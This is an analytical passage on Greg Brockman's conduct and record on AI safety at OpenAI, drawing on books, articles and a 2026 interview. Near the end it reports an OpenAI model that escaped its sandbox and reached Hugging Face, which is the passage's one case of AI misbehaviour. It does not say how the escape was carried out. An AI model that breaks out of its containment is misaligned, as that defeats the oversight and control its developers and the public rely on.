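An OpenAI spokesperson denied the bullying charge, telling Goldman that Sutskever's claims "aren't true". The spokesperson pointed to Sutskever's signature on the petition to reinstate both men and to the board's independent review, which had concluded that they were the right leaders for OpenAI.

Sutskever's signature is weak evidence that he had withdrawn his complaint. He testified that he backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune, and he could have signed for the same reason.

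The review by the law firm WilmerHale deserves more weight, but the new board hired the firm to examine the events behind Altman's dismissal, and its findings leave open whether Brockman bullied anyone. The firm found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board but concluded that his actions did not require his removal, as Kahn and colleagues report. When OpenAI announced the result in March 2024, it expressed confidence in Altman and Brockman, but the board could have confidence in Brockman as a leader even if he was hard to work for. The lawyers briefed two directors orally instead of writing a full report, and OpenAI published a summary of about 800 words. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, called the review thorough and independent, while one employee whom the lawyers interviewed thought they cared only about the days of the crisis.

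Brockman has been more conciliatory than OpenAI's spokesperson. When Stratechery asked him in 2026 what had happened in November 2023, he blamed "interpersonal tensions" that "we had not sufficiently gotten ahead of". He concluded that hard conversations should happen early. He also conceded that OpenAI had carried a lot of "management debt" a couple of years before. This comes close to accepting the books' description of the company, but he said "we" throughout and named nothing he had done himself. When asked whether the crisis was connected with his later sabbatical, he talked about tensions in general and did not say.

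### The leave of 2024 and the larger role

Brockman announced the sabbatical in August 2024, nine months after the crisis. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he called it his "first time to relax since cofounding OpenAI". One source told Kahn and colleagues that Brockman had been "voluntold" to go, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had met with him and told him to take time off. OpenAI maintains that the decision was entirely Brockman's and that he had told the whole company he would be back.

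These versions can be reconciled, because Brockman could have agreed to a break that Altman urged him to take. If Altman did urge it, he finally did what staff had been asking for, but only after the complaints had helped turn Murati and Sutskever against him.

Brockman returned in November 2024, earlier than he had planned. He wrote to staff that he and Altman had been designing a role for him focused on "significant technical challenges". Within weeks he had a new group called Scaling, which combined the engineers who trained the models with those who ran them for customers. This gave him a staff and a field of his own, which dealt with one cause of the trouble. Before the leave he had no portfolio, so nearly every project he joined belonged to somebody else.

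His best-placed critics, Sutskever and Murati, had also left. The podcast *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Murati as the four most powerful people at OpenAI before the crisis. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Murati announced her departure that September, while Brockman was away. His return is therefore weak evidence of whether they had been right about him.

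Later praise of Brockman describes much the same man. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip maker AMD, negotiated a deal with him worth tens of billions of dollars in 2025, and told Goldman that she loved his "maniacal focus" on computing power. She recalled that most partners start small and expand, while Brockman wanted everything at once. That quality is useful for securing chips and data centres, but it could be miserable for an engineer who received his messages at night. Hao's claim that he listened only to Altman also has some later support, though it is second-hand. A consultant with friends at OpenAI told Goldman that Brockman "does not go sideways with Sam on company strategy".

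Brockman says he has changed. He told Stratechery that he had learned to move a team forward without writing the code himself, and that letting go had been difficult. Hao and Hagey could not test this, because their books came out only six months after his return. The best evidence would come from the people who work under him now, but the only one who speaks in Goldman's profile is Peter Hoeschele, who praises him while reporting to him. Brockman's formal position has certainly changed. In 2023 colleagues complained that he behaved like a second chief executive without the authority of one, and by the summer of 2026 he was in charge of the ChatGPT business.

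## How the books judge his commitment to safety, and the responses to them

Hao gives the fullest account of how Brockman justified OpenAI's pursuit of AGI. When he hosted her visit in August 2019, he argued that AGI was coming whether or not OpenAI built it. OpenAI could still influence "the initial conditions under which it's born", but only if it stayed ahead of other laboratories. This argument makes danger a reason to move quickly, because the more dangerous AGI is, the more it matters that careful people build it first.

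Hao asked Brockman what harms he foresaw and how OpenAI would share the benefits, and she found his answers vague. He compared AGI to fire and cars, which help people greatly but have drawbacks, and to power companies, which are centralised but supply something cheap and useful to everyone. He could not explain how OpenAI would become anything like a utility. He was much firmer about the aim, and told her he did not want a world in which all the value ended up in one place.

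### "First or perish"

Hao concludes that OpenAI justified almost everything else it did by its belief that it must be "first or perish." In her account, the race set the pace of research, and OpenAI used it to justify using enormous amounts of computing power and data, and keeping its work secret after promising openness.

Brockman's vague answers don't prove this, because a person can sincerely fear a technology that does not exist yet without being able to describe what it will do. But the answers do expose a gap in his argument. Getting to AGI first only helps if OpenAI knows which initial conditions are good, and he could not tell Hao much about them. Any rival that thought well of itself could make the same argument, and then every laboratory would have a reason to race.

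OpenAI's charter addressed this. Amodei began drafting it in early 2018 and discussed it for weeks with Altman and Brockman. Its "merge and assist" clause committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. The clause is the best evidence against Hao's reading, since an organisation that meant to honour it would not need to be first.

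However, the clause had lost much of its force by the time Hao visited. According to a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei discovered a provision in June 2019 that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Microsoft's first investment was closing at the time. Amodei confronted Altman, who denied the provision was there until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. It is unclear whether Brockman knew of the provision when he talked to Hao two months later.

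Hao's conclusion is more convincing about what OpenAI permitted itself to do than about why it acted. OpenAI had other reasons for secrecy, including fear of misuse and the commercial value of its research, and it needed a lot of hardware because larger models worked better. Brockman also wasn't the only person making these decisions. But his argument gave OpenAI a way to defend each decision as a safety measure, and he didn't tell Hao at what point the argument would stop applying.

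Hao's verdict on Brockman also reflects her own view of AI safety. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of *Empire of AI*, she describes a split between "Doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and "Boomers", who want to build it as fast as possible. She thinks the two camps were "preaching from the same bible", because both treated AGI as close to inevitable and wanted to control it themselves. So when she finds Brockman's answers unsatisfactory, she is more concerned with the environment, labour and the concentration of power than with whether he takes human extinction seriously enough.

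Hao writes in the chapter that Anthropic's founders, Amodei among them, took the danger of AI devastating civilisation more seriously than "Altman and the other OpenAI executives" did. Brockman was one of those executives, but she does not name him there, and in her account the conduct that alarmed Amodei was Altman's. That phrase alone is too general to establish Brockman's view.

### Hagey's later reporting and the "countries plan"

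The published extracts and summaries of *Genius Makers* and *The Optimist* do not seem to attribute any view of AI risk to Brockman. Metz traces the founding of OpenAI to Musk's fear of AI, and Hagey directs her charges about safety at Altman.

Hagey reported on Brockman's attitude to safety in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article about the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Amodei and Brockman quarreled early on over whether OpenAI might one day sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei, unlike Brockman, found the idea completely unacceptable. The quarrel was also personal. Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models, and felt that his colleagues overlooked him, for instance when they left him out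 of a meeting with Barack Obama.

Farrow and Marantz give a fuller account of the dispute over governments. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid an arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. He recalls that whatever he said, Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and "How do we win?"

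According to several interviews and records from the time, Brockman then made a counterproposal that OpenAI raise money by getting rival governments, including China's and Russia's, to compete for its technology, possibly in an auction. The idea became known inside the company as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the goal was to create "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party has a selfish reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off. Under the plan, each government would pay for fear of what would happen if only the others did. Executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, but dropped it later that month after several employees talked about quitting.

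Brockman says he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments. An OpenAI representative told the magazine that people had casually discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations, such as something like an International Space Station for AI, and called any stronger description "utterly ridiculous". thezvi thinks the evidence shows that the plan was "actually rather serious", but also finds the article mostly fair, with a tendency to make things look suspicious.

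The approach to a donor and the talk of resignations support thezvi's view, because people seldom threaten to quit over a passing remark. But they don't show whether Brockman would have sold AGI to Russia or only wanted to use the prospect to raise money.

Some of the witnesses have an interest in the matter. Clark later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, who had hired Hedley. Amodei also wrote in his private notes that when he pressed Brockman on his priorities, Brockman answered "money and power", which Brockman disputes. Hedley's recollection is about nine years old, and an adviser whose presentation failed may remember the opposition unkindly. But Brockman told Hao something similar in 2019, when Brockman was trying to make a good impression. In both accounts, he treats winning as necessary for everything else.

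### The disputed safety reviews of GPT-4

The most specific safety allegations from the period before the board crisis are about Altman. Farrow and Marantz report that in December 2022 he assured the board that a safety panel had approved a range of features in the forthcoming GPT-4 model. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users fine-tune the model for particular tasks and another that deployed it as a personal assistant. Altman also neglected to tell the board that Microsoft had released an early version in India without completing a required review.

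A similar dispute followed in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo. According to Sutskever's memos, Altman told Murati that the model did not need safety approval and cited the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. When she checked with Kwon, he wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI says the matter was "not a big deal".

None of this reporting accuses Brockman of misleading anyone about the reviews. He was a director, so Altman may have misled him along with the rest of the board. But he was also a senior executive and could have known more than Toner did, though the reporting does not establish that.

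Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022 and that OpenAI waited six months to launch it. This indirectly supports his claim that the company was careful. But he mentioned the delay while explaining that OpenAI launched ChatGPT first to test the infrastructure for serving such models. The delay also doesn't show that the safety panel did its work.

### The statement after Jan Leike's resignation

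Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which was set up to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team as a separate group. On 17 May Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for some time. Silicon Republic quotes his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had found it harder and harder to get crucial research done.

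The reply came the next day from Brockman's account, signed "Sam and Greg". In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, he and Altman thanked Leike and defended the company's record. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely. In 2023 it had also adopted its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for assessing dangerous capabilities. They expected future systems to use tools to act on users' behalf, and admitted that making those systems safe would take an enormous amount of work. They did not know when such systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar for release, and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

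That last sentence is the most useful one in the statement, because outsiders can compare it with what OpenAI later does. The rest mostly doesn't address Leike's complaint about priorities and resources. In 2023 OpenAI had promised his team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that the team received between 1 and 2 per cent, which OpenAI disputes. The statement mentions neither the promise nor the team. In a separate post, Altman conceded that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do".

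Brockman shares responsibility for the statement because he signed and posted it, but nobody outside the company can tell which of the two men wrote which parts. The statement is better evidence of the position he was willing to defend than of what he personally did for safety.

The two men also took credit for calling for international governance of AGI "before such calls were popular". In autumn 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that Fortune (2025) describes as opposing politicians it sees as holding back the AI industry, and another $25 million to the pro-Trump MAGA Inc., according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. Someone can want international rules for AGI and still object to particular domestic laws, but Brockman has given far more money to oppose such laws than he is known to have given to support international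 rules.

### Brockman on alignment in 2026

Brockman still reasons much as he did in 2019. He told Stratechery he had gone into the field to see whether he could "help AI go slightly better than it would without me", which again assumes the technology is coming anyway. He now talks more about pace, and said safety, security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) were requirements alongside capability and were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". He also said people must always keep oversight and control of AI.

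He was there to promote Astra, which he called OpenAI's most aligned model yet. It was the first model the company had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. The interviewer pressed him on a recent failure, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The interviewer asked why OpenAI, which had been talking about the dangers of models with hacking skills since February, had not used one to test its own sandbox.

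Brockman replied that the company did have a sandbox and that the model had been "very creative" in getting out. He said earlier models would have found far fewer weaknesses, but acknowledged that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time" to start. OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used Astra to look for flaws. These are substantial measures, but OpenAI took them after the failure. He also said that some of his best engineers had anticipated such models and started early in the year to design a sandbox as secure as cloud infrastructure allowed. He did not say when they finished it or whether the escaped model had been running in it.

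Another of his stories shows how he weighs speed against understanding. A month before a deadline for OpenAI's own chip, an AI model had optimised the design, and the engineers could either study its changes or let it find more. Automated checks had shown that the design was correct, so they let the model continue and read the changes afterwards. Brockman defended this as safe because the team had built the design so that they could verify the results, and he insisted that people must still understand and answer for the systems they create. This is reasonable for a chip, because engineers can check whether a circuit does what it should, but it is much harder to check whether a general-purpose model will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

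The interviewer finally asked whether giving AI systems fewer rules and letting them work things out would lead to systems nobody could control. Brockman said that OpenAI would keep raising its standards and that he could see a way to make models easier to monitor. He also cited the company's "good track record" and "good mission". He described safety work more specifically than he had with Hao, but on the hardest question he again asked the listener to trust OpenAI.

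### Replies, reviews and a correction

Brockman does not appear to have replied publicly to any of the three books. The responses have come from Altman and OpenAI. The fullest was a private email Altman sent to staff after Hao's profile appeared in February 2020, in which he called the profile "clearly bad", though not catastrophic. He accepted its criticism that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality, but wanted to deal with this through OpenAI's public messaging. He was most troubled that someone had leaked internal documents. Hao, who published the email in her book, writes that OpenAI then did not speak to her for three years.

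In a 2025 post about the forthcoming books, Altman said that OpenAI had taken part in only two, Hagey's and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance, and complained that some people were intent on twisting things. He did not name Hao. OpenAI has been silent since *Empire of AI* came out, so nobody at the company has publicly identified an error in her account of Brockman, though that is not evidence that she is right.

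Transformer's reviewer had reservations about Hagey's deference to Altman in *The Optimist*. Hao's sharpest critic has been Andy Masley, a writer on AI and the environment, who argued in late 2025 that *Empire of AI* misleads readers about how much water AI uses. He found that Hao had overstated the water needs of a planned Google data centre in Chile, relative to those of the local population, by a factor of about a thousand. Hao acknowledged the error, which apparently came from a confusion of units in an official document.

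That mistake weakens her argument about resource use, one of the three things she says the race to be first was used to justify. It doesn't affect her interviews with Brockman, which she conducted herself.
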